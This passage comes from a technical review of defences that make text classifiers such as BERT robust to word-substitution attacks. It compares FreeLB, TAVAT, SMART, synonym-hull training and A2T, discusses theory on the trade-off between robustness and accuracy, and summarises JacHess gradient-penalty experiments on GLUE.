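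Averaging also makes the training milder. With three steps, a third of FreeLB's loss comes from the random start, where the text is practically unaltered. *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods by approximating each step's effect as a separate increase in the loss. After k steps, plain PGD's loss contains k increases, while the paper calculates that FreeLB's contains (k + 1)/2 on average, so three steps give 3 for PGD and 2 for FreeLB. However, the paper's formula averages the losses after steps 1 to k, while the published FreeLB algorithm averages from the random start to step k − 1. That gives (k − 1)/2, or 1 for three steps. FreeLB therefore trains on a much weaker perturbation than plain PGD at the same ε, step size and number of steps.

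*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020), short for token-aware virtual adversarial training, builds on FreeLB but adapts the shifts to individual tokens. It stores the latest shift for every vocabulary entry and starts from that shift when the token next occurs. The idea is that "dull" means much the same in different reviews, so a direction that raised the loss in one review is a better starting point in another than random noise. For BERT, this requires storing about 23 million numbers (30,000 vocabulary entries × 768 dimensions).

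TAVAT also normalises the gradient for each token separately. It then multiplies each token's new shift by the length of that token's previous shift, divided by the length of the longest previous shift in the text. If the previous shifts at "dull", "film" and "a" have lengths of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, the factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Li and Qiu intend this to let tokens with larger gradients shift further, but the size of each token's gradient cancels out in their formula, and a shift grows mainly when successive gradients point the same way. The model trains on the sum of these token-level shifts and a FreeLB-style shift for the whole text. Each can have length ε, so their sum can reach 2ε.

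Other methods replace the adversarial loss with a measure of how much the predictions change. In virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues tested alongside their one-step method, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

where P holds the class probabilities at the original embeddings and Q those at the shifted ones. It is zero when the two agree and 0.072 when the probability of one of two classes falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The formula does not involve the true label, so the method can also train on unlabelled text. Its gradient is zero at the original embeddings, where the divergence is at its minimum, and the search must therefore begin from a random shift. Li and Qiu use "virtual" in another sense. Their loss needs the true label, and only the examples are virtual, because they exist as embeddings and not as text.

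*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) fine-tunes BERT and similar models with a symmetrical version, KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), multiplied by a λ of 1, 3 or 5 and added to the clean loss. Its search takes a single gradient step and shifts each coordinate by at most 0.00001. Over a 128-token text, the total shift has a length of at most 0.003, about the same as the limit that Altinisik and colleagues set for PGD-AT. SMART also penalises changes in the model's predictions from one update to the next, so its results do not isolate the effect of the shifted embeddings.

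TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed for images, also starts from the clean loss. For two classes, let f(x) be a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. TRADES adds the largest value of

φ(f(x) f(x′)/λ)

over all allowed inputs x′, where φ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss. The term is large when x′ and the original x fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary. A larger λ puts more weight on clean accuracy, whereas in SMART it puts more weight on stability. With more classes, TRADES uses the KL divergence instead, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes.

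A divergence term rewards stable predictions, whether they are right or wrong. If the classifier mislabels a text, the term encourages the same wrong label throughout the ball, and only the clean loss pushes the prediction towards the true label. The adversarial losses of plain PGD and FreeLB always push towards the true label.

### Most shifted embeddings match no word

The main objection to all these methods is that an attacker changes words, while the training produces vectors that almost never match a real word's embedding. Miyato and colleagues accepted this and noted that an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They therefore presented their method as a way to improve accuracy on new text rather than as a defence.

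Zhu and colleagues argue that an adversary who can move embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who must choose real words. This is true only if the ball contains the attacker's substitutions. In the earlier example, a near-synonym of "dull" lay 1.5 units away, so training with ε = 0.1 covers only the first fifteenth of that distance. Several swaps need a larger ball, since nine swaps of 1.5 units each amount to a shift of 4.5 in the Frobenius norm.

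Small balls also contain many shifts that no attacker can produce, and making the model stable against them may lower clean accuracy without blocking any real attack. Training can protect against word swaps only indirectly, by also making the loss flatter outside the ball. Altinisik and colleagues identify how embedding shifts relate to changes in wording as a question for further research.

A larger ball would include more synonyms, but it could also include words with a different meaning. Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in their baseline model's embeddings. The model had learned these embeddings partly by predicting words from context, and both words fit the same places in a sentence. A ball around "good" that included "bad" would train a sentiment classifier to give both words the same label.

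### Training on synonyms instead of a ball

One alternative is to replace the ball with a region whose corners are real words. The convex hull of a word and its synonyms is the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings, with non-negative weights that add up to one. If "dull" is at (0, 0), "dreary" at (1.2, −0.9) and "tedious" at (0.4, 1.0), the hull is the triangle between them. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the point (0.44, −0.07). This point matches no word either, but the hull contains every listed substitute and does not extend in directions where there are no substitutes.

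The hull is also wider for words whose synonyms lie far apart, and it is a single point for a word with no synonyms, such as a name. If a classifier gave the correct label for every combination of points in the hulls of a text's words, no combination of the listed synonyms could change that label. Training does not guarantee this, because it only searches for combinations that the classifier mislabels and may miss some.

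Two defences work this way: ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination) and DNE (Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble). ASCC trains the model against the worst embedding it can find in the hull. DNE also trains within the hull, and at inference it combines predictions for many randomly altered versions of a text. In their comparison, Li and colleagues averaged the class scores of 100 versions for each AG News item and 16 for each film review. DNE is therefore much slower to run than a classifier trained with PGD or ASCC, which needs a single forward pass.

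Both methods need a synonym list before training starts, and they protect only against the substitutions it contains. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the defenders' list came from GloVe word embeddings, and the attackers' list came from counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also had an entry in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. When DNE used the attackers' list instead, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.7% to 44.9%. A real defender cannot choose the attacker's synonyms, so the lower figure is more realistic. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT need no synonym list.

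BERT's tokeniser can split a synonym into two tokens when the original word is a single token. Their embeddings then have no one-to-one match for averaging, so the defender must leave out such synonyms or find another way to represent them.

Word-level adversarial training avoids intermediate points by training on real sentences. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) introduces A2T ("Attacking to Training"), which gives equal weight to the loss on original texts and the loss on reworded ones. To reword a text, A2T first ranks the words by the size of the input gradient at each, averaging over the pieces of a split word. It then works down the ranking and replaces words with neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the new sentence must be similar enough to the old one, as measured by a small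 language model.

The gradient ranking takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas TextFooler ranks words by deleting each in turn and rerunning the classifier. The search is still too slow and takes too much memory to repeat for every batch, so A2T generates its examples before each pass through the training data, and only for part of the data. Because the weights change during the pass, some examples may no longer fool the model by the end of it. PGD computes new perturbations for every batch using the current weights, although its search is approximate.

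A2T needs a source of synonyms, a part-of-speech tagger and a similarity model. It also depends on the reworded sentence keeping its original label, which the tagger and similarity model can check only roughly. A variant called A2T-MLM uses BERT to generate the replacements. These tend to fit the sentence better but may change its meaning, because BERT might produce "good" as readily as "dull" in "a … film". If the original sentence was negative, training on the version with "good" teaches the classifier to label a favourable sentence negative.

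## What theory says about the two defences and about accuracy

A short calculation shows that, for small perturbations, a gradient penalty and adversarial training are nearly equivalent. Theory is less conclusive about clean accuracy. Some papers prove that robustness must reduce accuracy and others prove that it need not, but each proof rests on assumptions made with images in mind, some of which do not hold for text.

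### The worst small shift

If the input gradient is g, an attacker who can choose any shift δ of size up to ε can raise the loss by about

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g·δ = ε‖g‖*

The dual norm ‖g‖* is the largest value of g·δ over all shifts δ of size one. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the shift, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of g, and the worst shift points along g. If ε limits each coordinate separately, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, and the worst shift moves every coordinate by ε. For a gradient of (3, 4), the dual norm is 5 in the Euclidean case and 7 in the per-coordinate case.

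Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used this estimate to link the two defences. If training gives equal weight to the original input and the worst shifted one, then

½L(x) + ½L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖*

One-step adversarial training is thus approximately a gradient penalty of strength ε/2, or of strength ε if the model trains only on shifted inputs. This penalty uses the unsquared norm, whereas the usual form of double backpropagation squares it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the estimate closely matched their experiments with image networks, but warned that higher-order terms can dominate for larger perturbations.

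### A classifier with two weights

A logistic classifier with weights (3, 4) shows how quickly the estimate fails. Its loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin in favour of the correct label. At m = 2 the loss is 0.127 and the probability of the wrong label is 0.119. The gradient's length is that probability times the length of the weight vector, 0.119 × 5 = 0.596, so the estimated adversarial loss is 0.127 + 0.596ε. The worst Euclidean shift of length ε lowers the margin by exactly 5ε, so the exact adversarial loss is ln(1 + exp(5ε − 2)).

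| ε | Margin after the shift | Exact loss | First-order estimate | Estimate including curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.9 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.246 | 0.299 |
| 1.5 | −5.5 | 5.504 | 1.021 | 3.974 |

The first-order estimate is too low because it uses the initial slope throughout, while the loss rises more steeply as the margin shrinks and the probability of a wrong label grows. The slope is 0.596 at a margin of 2 but 1.34 at a margin of 1. The last column adds the second-order term ½(5ε)²p(1 − p), where p is the initial probability of the correct label. This correction is enough at ε = 0.2 but not at 1.5, the distance between "dull" and its near-synonym in the earlier example. The two defences are therefore nearly equivalent for small training perturbations, but this gives little evidence of how either one performs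 against a whole-word swap.

Finlay and Oberman turned the curvature error into a condition for robustness. They replaced the usual loss with the negative of the margin, which is below zero whenever the label is correct. No shift of size ε can then change the label if

(m − ω(ε)) / ‖g‖* ≥ ε

where ω(ε) is the largest amount by which this loss can exceed its linear estimate within distance ε. In the logistic example the margin is linear, so ω is zero and the classifier is safe up to 2/5 = 0.4. A transformer's margin is curved, and ω can only be estimated.

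Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that adversarial training of a logistic classifier differs from penalising large weights. The adversarial term is subtracted from the margin, inside the logarithm, so it has little effect on the loss once the classifier is confident. With ε = 0.2 and the weights above, the attack adds 0.186 to the loss at a margin of 2 but only 0.004 at a margin of 6, whereas a weight penalty adds the same amount at both.

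Goodfellow and colleagues expected adversarial training to hurt a model that already fits its training data poorly, though it might help one that overfits. On handwritten digits, the error of one large network fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs with adversarial training, although they also changed the rule for when to stop training. The link between adversarial training and a gradient penalty therefore does not determine whether clean accuracy rises or falls.

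### Splitting the PGD loss into two parts

In their 2025 paper on adaptive adversarial training, Zhu and colleagues extended the first-order argument to several steps. They took each step to be the raw gradient times the step size, δₜ = αgₜ₋₁. Each step then adds about δₜ·gₜ₋₁ = ‖δₜ‖²/α to the loss, and after k steps

L(x + δ₁ + … + δₖ) ≈ L(x) + (‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₖ‖²)/α

The first term is the clean loss, so plain PGD includes it indirectly even though it never trains on the original text. In Zhu and colleagues' version, FreeLB's averaging over three steps gives the squared steps weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, while PGD gives each a weight of 1. They used this difference to explain why PGD gained more robustness than FreeLB but lost more clean accuracy in their SST-2 measurements.

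The derivation drops the normalisation of the gradient, which changes the result. If each of the k steps has length α, the sum of the squared step lengths divided by α is kα. This doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it has no effect on training. The correct first-order term for normalised steps is α times the sum of the gradient norms, which is an unsquared penalty.

Zhu and colleagues' formula also omits the projection. With projection, once the perturbation reaches the edge of the ball, further steps can only change its direction, so the rise in loss stays near ε‖g‖ regardless of the number of steps. They justified the omission by citing Li and colleagues' finding that PGD gives more robustness without projection. The formula therefore fits PGD variants without projection better than it fits the standard algorithm.

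The remaining assumption is that the steps are small. In the logistic example with α = 0.2, three raw gradient steps have lengths of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.40, because the gradient grows with each step. The formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.07 + 0.19 + 0.79 = 1.05, but the actual rise is 1.63. Applying FreeLB's weights to the same terms gives 0.46, so PGD's adversarial part is 2.3 times as large, whereas the weights alone would give a ratio of 1.5.

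PGD puts more weight on the adversarial loss even without these approximations, because if the loss rises at every step, its final value exceeds the average. But the split does not show that more adversarial weight lowers clean accuracy, since the extra term could also reduce overfitting.

Zhu and colleagues used the split to design a method that multiplies each step by a learned weight and the whole shift by a factor β, so the model trains at x + β(w₁δ₁ + … + wₖδₖ). With equal weights, changing β only changes the size of the perturbation, so any benefit beyond that of a well-chosen step size would have to come from the learned weights.

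### Holding the perturbation fixed

The formula approximates the value of the adversarial loss, but training uses the gradient of that loss with respect to the model's weights θ. PGD treats the shift as a constant when computing this gradient, which changes the strength of the equivalent penalty.

For a single raw step δ = αg, the formula gives L(x) + α‖g‖². Differentiating the second term with respect to θ gives 2α(∂g/∂θ)ᵀg. With δ held fixed, the extra part of the PGD update is only

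(∂g/∂θ)ᵀδ = α(∂g/∂θ)ᵀg

which is the gradient of (α/2)‖g‖². PGD therefore trains as though the penalty were half as strong as the formula implies. In the earlier one-weight classifier with w = 1, e = 1 and α = 0.1, the shift changes the weight gradient by 0.0021. The halved penalty predicts 0.0019 and the full one 0.0039.

Finlay and Oberman reached the same coefficient by subtracting a penalty of ‖δ‖²/(2α) from the attacker's gain instead of limiting the size of the shift δ. If the loss is linear, the best shift is αg, and the attacker's net gain is (α/2)‖g‖². If the curvature is at most C and α is below 1/C, the net gain is at most (α/2)‖g‖²/(1 − αC).

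A normalised step causes no halving. Holding δ = εg/‖g‖ fixed gives ε(∂g/∂θ)ᵀg/‖g‖, which is exactly the gradient of ε‖g‖. The halving occurs with a raw step because the step grows with the gradient, and an update that holds the step fixed ignores this growth. This difference matters when comparing experiments, because a squared penalty with λ = 0.05 corresponds to one small raw step with α = 0.1, but no single λ corresponds to a normalised step for all texts. The halving applies equally to PGD and FreeLB, so it does not change the comparison between them.

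### When the true label changes within the ball

Any loss of clean accuracy has to come from what the classifier learns, and Zhang and colleagues began by separating two kinds of error:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered examples that the classifier mislabels. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that some allowed shift can push across the decision boundary. In the ten-sentence table of the first section, natural error is 20% and the attack shows that boundary error is at least 50%, so robust error is at least 70%. The equation holds for every classifier, so we cannot conclude from it alone that lowering one error raises the other.

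Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches every ε. A classifier that follows this rule makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker who can move an input by ε can always reach the other class. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, achieved by a classifier that always answers "positive", since it is wrong on half the unaltered inputs and no attack can change its answer.

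The example assumes that the attacker can change the true label. When an input crosses into the neighbouring interval, a classifier that changes its answer is correct, but the definition of robustness counts this as an error. Researchers usually exclude such cases for images by keeping ε so small that the change to the image is invisible.

The premise sometimes holds for text. TextFooler reverses the opinion when it replaces "riveting" with "baffling", and a large embedding ball around "good" may contain "bad".

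*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) found that training language models to be more robust to synonym swaps also made them more likely to keep their answer when an antonym had changed the correct one. The paper's own method reduced this problem but lost some robustness to synonym swaps. The experiments cover only sentence-pair tasks, where swapping in an antonym is more likely to change the correct answer. They also don't show a loss of clean accuracy, which would fall only to the extent that ordinary test examples require the same distinctions between words.

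### Weak cues that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case where robustness and accuracy conflict even with unlimited data. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and equals its negative otherwise. Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

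With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can move every feature by 0.06, the average usually has the wrong sign, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The attack hardly changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

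No cleverer classifier can escape the conflict. Consider an input whose strong feature is positive and whose weak features point to negative. In ordinary data, this is a negative example with a misleading strong feature, which describes 5% of negatives. Under attack, it is what 95% of positives look like. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so answering "negative" helps on 5% of ordinary negatives and fails on 95% of attacked positives. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy under attack of at most

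δ × p/(1 − p)

where δ is now an error rate. With p = 0.95, clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%.

Text classifiers probably combine weak cues. If "film" were slightly more common in positive reviews and "movie" in negative ones, a classifier could gain a little accuracy from the difference, and an attacker could reverse that cue without changing the review's meaning. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the last few points of test accuracy in image networks came with much larger input gradients, which is consistent with this.

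The theorem also requires the attacker to reverse nearly all the weak features. Word-substitution attacks are often limited to a share of the words, such as the 10% that Li and colleagues allowed in long film reviews. If the attacker could reverse only a tenth of the weak features in the example, the average would fall from 0.030 to 0.024 and its sign would still be right 99.2% of the time. Real classifiers will do worse than this because an attacker can choose the most influential words, but the proof does not apply to attacks limited in this way.

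The result also depends on the shape of the allowed region. The proof limits the change to each coordinate separately, as SMART does, while PGD and FreeLB usually set one Euclidean limit for the whole text. Moving 10,000 weak features by 0.06 each is a Euclidean shift of 6, but flipping the strong feature from +1 to −1 is a shift of only 2. Under a Euclidean limit, the average of the weak features is therefore harder to reverse than the strong feature, and this particular conflict disappears. Another distribution could produce a conflict under a Euclidean limit, but the theorem does not establish one for the usual embedding ball.

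### When the classes are far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied that neither construction resembles real image collections. They call classes r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. When classes are r-separated, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to shifts of size r.

The proof constructs such a classifier, which assigns each input to the nearest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a shift of length r, it is at most r from its own class and at least r from the others, so its own class is still no farther away than any other. The classifier's scores also change by at most 1/r per unit of distance, and a gradient penalty encourages this kind of smoothness.

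Yang and colleagues then measured the distances between images with different labels in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differed by at least 0.212 in some colour value, while attacks usually change each value by no more than 0.031. The other three collections were also separated, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. The inputs of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because the noise in them has no limit and the classes overlap.

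The measurements are weaker evidence than the theorem because they cover only the images collected so far, while the proof requires the distance to every input that could occur. Separation in a sample also does not show that the classes are learnable. If a coin toss decided each label, distinct images would still be far apart, but nobody could predict the label of a new one. The result shows that a robust and accurate classifier can exist, but leaves open whether training can find it.

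In text, the classes may be too close together for the theorem to apply at a useful radius. "A good film" and "a bad film" are exactly as far apart as the embeddings of "good" and "bad". To protect against synonyms 1.5 units away, the theorem would apply only if opposite words were at least 3 units apart. The classes could easily be separated at the radius of 0.1 used in the earlier PGD example, but robustness at that radius does not protect against word swaps.

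Synonym lists can replace distance, but the condition then becomes that no sentence can be reached from both a positive and a negative one. Suppose annotators labelled "The acting is good" positive and "The acting is passable" negative, and an attacker may replace both "good" and "passable" with "fine". Both sentences can then become "The acting is fine", so no classifier can be robust for both originals.

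Yang and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy seen in practice to training methods. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training gave 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%, and a gradient penalty gave 80.7% and 21.3%. The adversarially trained network had 99.8% clean accuracy on its training images, so it had the capacity to fit them but failed to generalise. Adding dropout raised its clean accuracy only to 85.2%.

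Researchers still disagree about what causes the loss of clean accuracy in image classifiers. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found on CIFAR-10 that weakening the perturbations of training images near the decision boundary hardly changed robustness, while choosing a suitable perturbation size for those images improved clean accuracy. This supports the view that part of the usual loss is avoidable.

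### When there is too little training data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed how accuracy can fall even if every altered example keeps its true label and a perfect model exists. Their explanation is that many models can fit the training data, and adversarial examples can lead training to a less accurate one.

Their simplest case is a linear model with three weights. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, which are (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct before, is off by ½.

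The effect on accuracy depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary data. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, the model's average squared error is the sum, over the features, of the squared error in each weight times the variance of its feature. With variances of 1 for the first feature and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 2.75. If both variances are 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5. Enough varied examples would determine all three weights, and the problem would disappear.

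On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy less as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found, most clearly on handwritten digits, that it improved accuracy when examples were few and reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues discuss a theoretical model by Min and colleagues that could fit both results, because the loss of accuracy in it first grows and then shrinks with more data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, and argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

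If a shortage of data causes the loss of accuracy, unlabelled examples should help. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary classifier, uses it to label extra inputs, and then trains a robust classifier on everything. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the loss of accuracy for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, robust self-training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training without the extra images still gave higher clean accuracy, at 95.2%.

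This account fits text better than the others in one respect, because BERT has far more weights than a typical fine-tuning set has examples. Zhu and Rao (*Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, 2023) trained BERT on SST-2 with FreeLB, TAVAT and a related method. The loss under PGD attack fell to almost zero on the training sentences within a few epochs (passes through the data) but kept rising on test sentences. They concluded that the model had memorised the perturbed examples. More dropout, which had helped Yang and colleagues' image networks, lowered BERT's accuracy under attack. These results show that robustness generalises poorly from limited text, but not that the same mechanism lowers clean accuracy.

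Two premises remain doubtful. Raghunathan and colleagues list synonym replacement among the changes that preserve labels, but only careful replacements do. Their model also starts without prior knowledge and is biased towards small weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from weights already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. Pre-training may therefore supply some of the information that the extra images supplied on CIFAR-10, so BERT could lose less accuracy than an image network trained from scratch.

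## Experiments with gradient penalties on text models

The best evidence that a gradient penalty can compete with adversarial training comes from experiments on image models. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) reported 52% accuracy under attack on ImageNet with a gradient penalty and 56% with PGD adversarial training. This 4-point gap is far smaller than the 22-point gap that Yang and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10.

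The ImageNet result may not hold for text, because a whole-word swap may be too large for the gradient at the original word to predict its effect. The image comparison also tested both defences against the kind of shift that PGD uses in training. Synonym swaps often fall outside the training ball, so PGD training may lose its small lead on text.

There is little direct evidence on text. Jukić and Šnajder corrupted their test texts at random, and Li, He and colleagues combined the penalty with a form of adversarial training. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalised the gradient only at selected tokens. None of these studies trained a transformer with an input-gradient penalty alone and then attacked it with synonym swaps. Their experiments provide more evidence about clean accuracy than about robustness to such attacks.

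### JacHess and clean accuracy on GLUE

Jukić and Šnajder designed JacHess, a penalty on the Jacobian and Hessian norms of hidden layers, mainly to improve accuracy on new text. They fine-tuned BERT, three OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion weights, and LLaMA-2 with 7 billion. For the two largest models they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

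The experiments covered eight GLUE tasks, including classifying sentiment (SST-2) and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The GLUE average combines accuracy on some tasks with F1 scores or correlations on others. Training used at most 10,000 examples per task, and each result is an average over five seeds.

JacHess can compute its penalty on the training texts or on separate unlabelled texts, of which Jukić and Šnajder used 1,000. They compared it with several other methods. The closest of these to a plain input-gradient penalty is Hoffman and colleagues' penalty on the Jacobian of the class scores. The table gives scores out of 100, with the class-score penalty computed on training texts and JacHess on unlabelled ones.

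| Model | GLUE, ordinary | GLUE, class-score penalty | GLUE, JacHess | SST-2, ordinary | SST-2, class-score penalty | SST-2, JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 74.9 | 78.3 | 89.4 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| OPT-125M | 69.4 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 88.3 | 87.2 | 88.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 84.6 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 | 84.6 | 87.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | 95.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 86.8 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 97.3 |

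The class-score penalty lowered SST-2 accuracy for all five models, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. On unlabelled texts, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The consistency suggests a small real loss, but all five models were tested on the same 872 sentences, so their results are not independent. A weaker penalty might have avoided the loss. Across all eight tasks, the class-score penalty changed each model's average by at most 0.3 points, except for LLaMA-2's, which fell by 1.6.

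JacHess raised the average GLUE score by 2.0 to 4.5 points using unlabelled texts and by 0.8 to 3.0 points using training texts. The gains were uneven across tasks. BERT's score on CoLA rose from 46.6 to 55.7, which accounts for more than a third of the rise in its average. On SST-2, the gains with unlabelled texts ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points and were statistically significant for two of the five models. The significance test compared runs with different seeds, so it does not include the uncertainty from the small number of test sentences.

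Jukić and Šnajder also compared JacHess with task-adaptive pre-training, which continues a model's original word-prediction training on unlabelled texts from the task. JacHess scored 0.6 to 2.0 points higher on average, so the extra unlabelled texts do not explain its whole gain. It also did better on every model than both an ordinary weight penalty and sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

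Two features of the experiment may favour JacHess. Jukić and Šnajder compared versions of their method on the same development sets they used for the final scores. They also limited the training data, which leaves more room for overfitting. A penalty can reduce overfitting, so the gains may be smaller with the full training sets.

### Curvature and the choice of layers

Most of the improvement seems to come from the Hessian part of the penalty. Jukić and Šnajder varied how many output dimensions per layer contributed to it. When they used none, which left only the Jacobian part, the GLUE average across the five models was 0.4 points above ordinary fine-tuning, and OPT-1.3B did slightly worse than with no penalty. With ten dimensions, the mean gain was 2.9 points. With fifty, the gains were smaller and BERT's almost disappeared, which they attributed to excessive smoothing.

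The Hessian penalty encourages lower curvature, which should make the slope at the original embedding a better guide over longer distances. A defence against word swaps needs this, but the experiment shows only that penalising curvature helped on unaltered text.

The distribution of the penalty across layers also mattered. JacHess normally penalises the most sensitive layers least. When Jukić and Šnajder reversed this, the average fell below that of ordinary fine-tuning for all five models, from 86.8 to 81.9 for LLaMA-2. Equal weights for all layers came within 1.3 points of the best version. Applying the method only to the class scores gave smaller gains for four models and lowered BERT's average from 75.2 to 74.3. The effect of a gradient penalty on clean accuracy therefore depends on which outputs it covers and how strongly.

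Training LLaMA-2 took 3.2 times as long when there were as many unlabelled texts as training examples. Jukić and Šnajder estimated that it would take about 1.2 times as long with a tenth as many unlabelled texts, the proportion they usually used. For LLaMA-2 and OPT-6.7B, using more than 1,000 unlabelled texts raised the scores only slightly, although the results varied less between seeds.

### Calibration and randomly damaged text

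Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. It groups predictions with similar confidence and averages the gaps across groups. If 85% of the predictions made with about 90% confidence are correct, that group's gap is 5 points. On the six two-class tasks in GLUE, JacHess reduced this error from 0.042 to 0.035 for BERT and from 0.034 to 0.017 for LLaMA-2.

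The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.213 to 0.184 for BERT and from 0.167 to 0.089 for LLaMA-2. The score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so some of this improvement reflects more correct predictions. Better calibration does not imply robustness to attack, since a classifier can be well calibrated on ordinary text and still change its label after a synonym swap.

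To test robustness, Jukić and Šnajder first added random noise to the embeddings. JacHess stayed more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning as the noise grew, but this test closely matches the penalty itself. If v is a vector of independent standard normal values and δ scales the noise, then for small δ

mean of ‖J(δv)‖² = δ²‖J‖²

The average squared change in the output is therefore proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the same norm that JacHess penalises. An attacker would choose the worst direction, and random noise has almost no component in that direction.

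In a second test, they replaced a random share of the tokens with a marker for unknown words. With 20% replaced, BERT scored 67.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.9 with JacHess. JacHess already led by 3.1 points on intact text, which is more than half of this 5.8-point advantage. The next table compares each model's GLUE average on intact text with its average after 20% replacement. Both penalties use unlabelled texts.

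| Model | Ordinary | Class-score penalty | JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 → 67.1 (−8.1) | 75.3 → 68.0 (−7.3) | 78.3 → 72.9 (−5.4) |
| OPT-125M | 69.4 → 61.3 (−8.1) | 70.4 → 64.2 (−6.2) | 73.9 → 70.4 (−3.5) |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 → 78.7 (−5.7) | 85.0 → 79.9 (−5.1) | 87.0 → 81.3 (−5.7) |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 86.8 → 78.6 (−8.2) | 86.3 → 80.4 (−5.9) | 89.5 → 82.9 (−6.6) |

JacHess had the highest accuracy in every row, but on OPT-6.7B its accuracy fell as much when the text was damaged as that of ordinary fine-tuning. On the two larger models, accuracy fell least with the class-score penalty. Penalties therefore seem to make models somewhat less dependent on individual tokens, though perhaps not enough to withstand an attacker who picks the most influential words. Random replacement can also remove the only word that determines the correct label, and then no defence could recover the label.

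In one comparison, models trained with the class-score penalty on unlabelled SST-2 sentences were slightly less accurate on clean SST-2 text but slightly more accurate on longer film reviews from IMDb. OPT-6.7B lost 0.7 points on SST-2 and gained 0.9 on IMDb, while LLaMA-2 lost 0.2 and gained 0.8.

### A penalty combined with virtual adversarial training

Li, He and colleagues used an input-gradient penalty in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* to improve the lists of words that explain a classifier's decisions. An explanation is faithful if the listed words determine the prediction. Sufficiency, one of the measures they used, tests whether the prediction stays the same when the classifier is given only those words.

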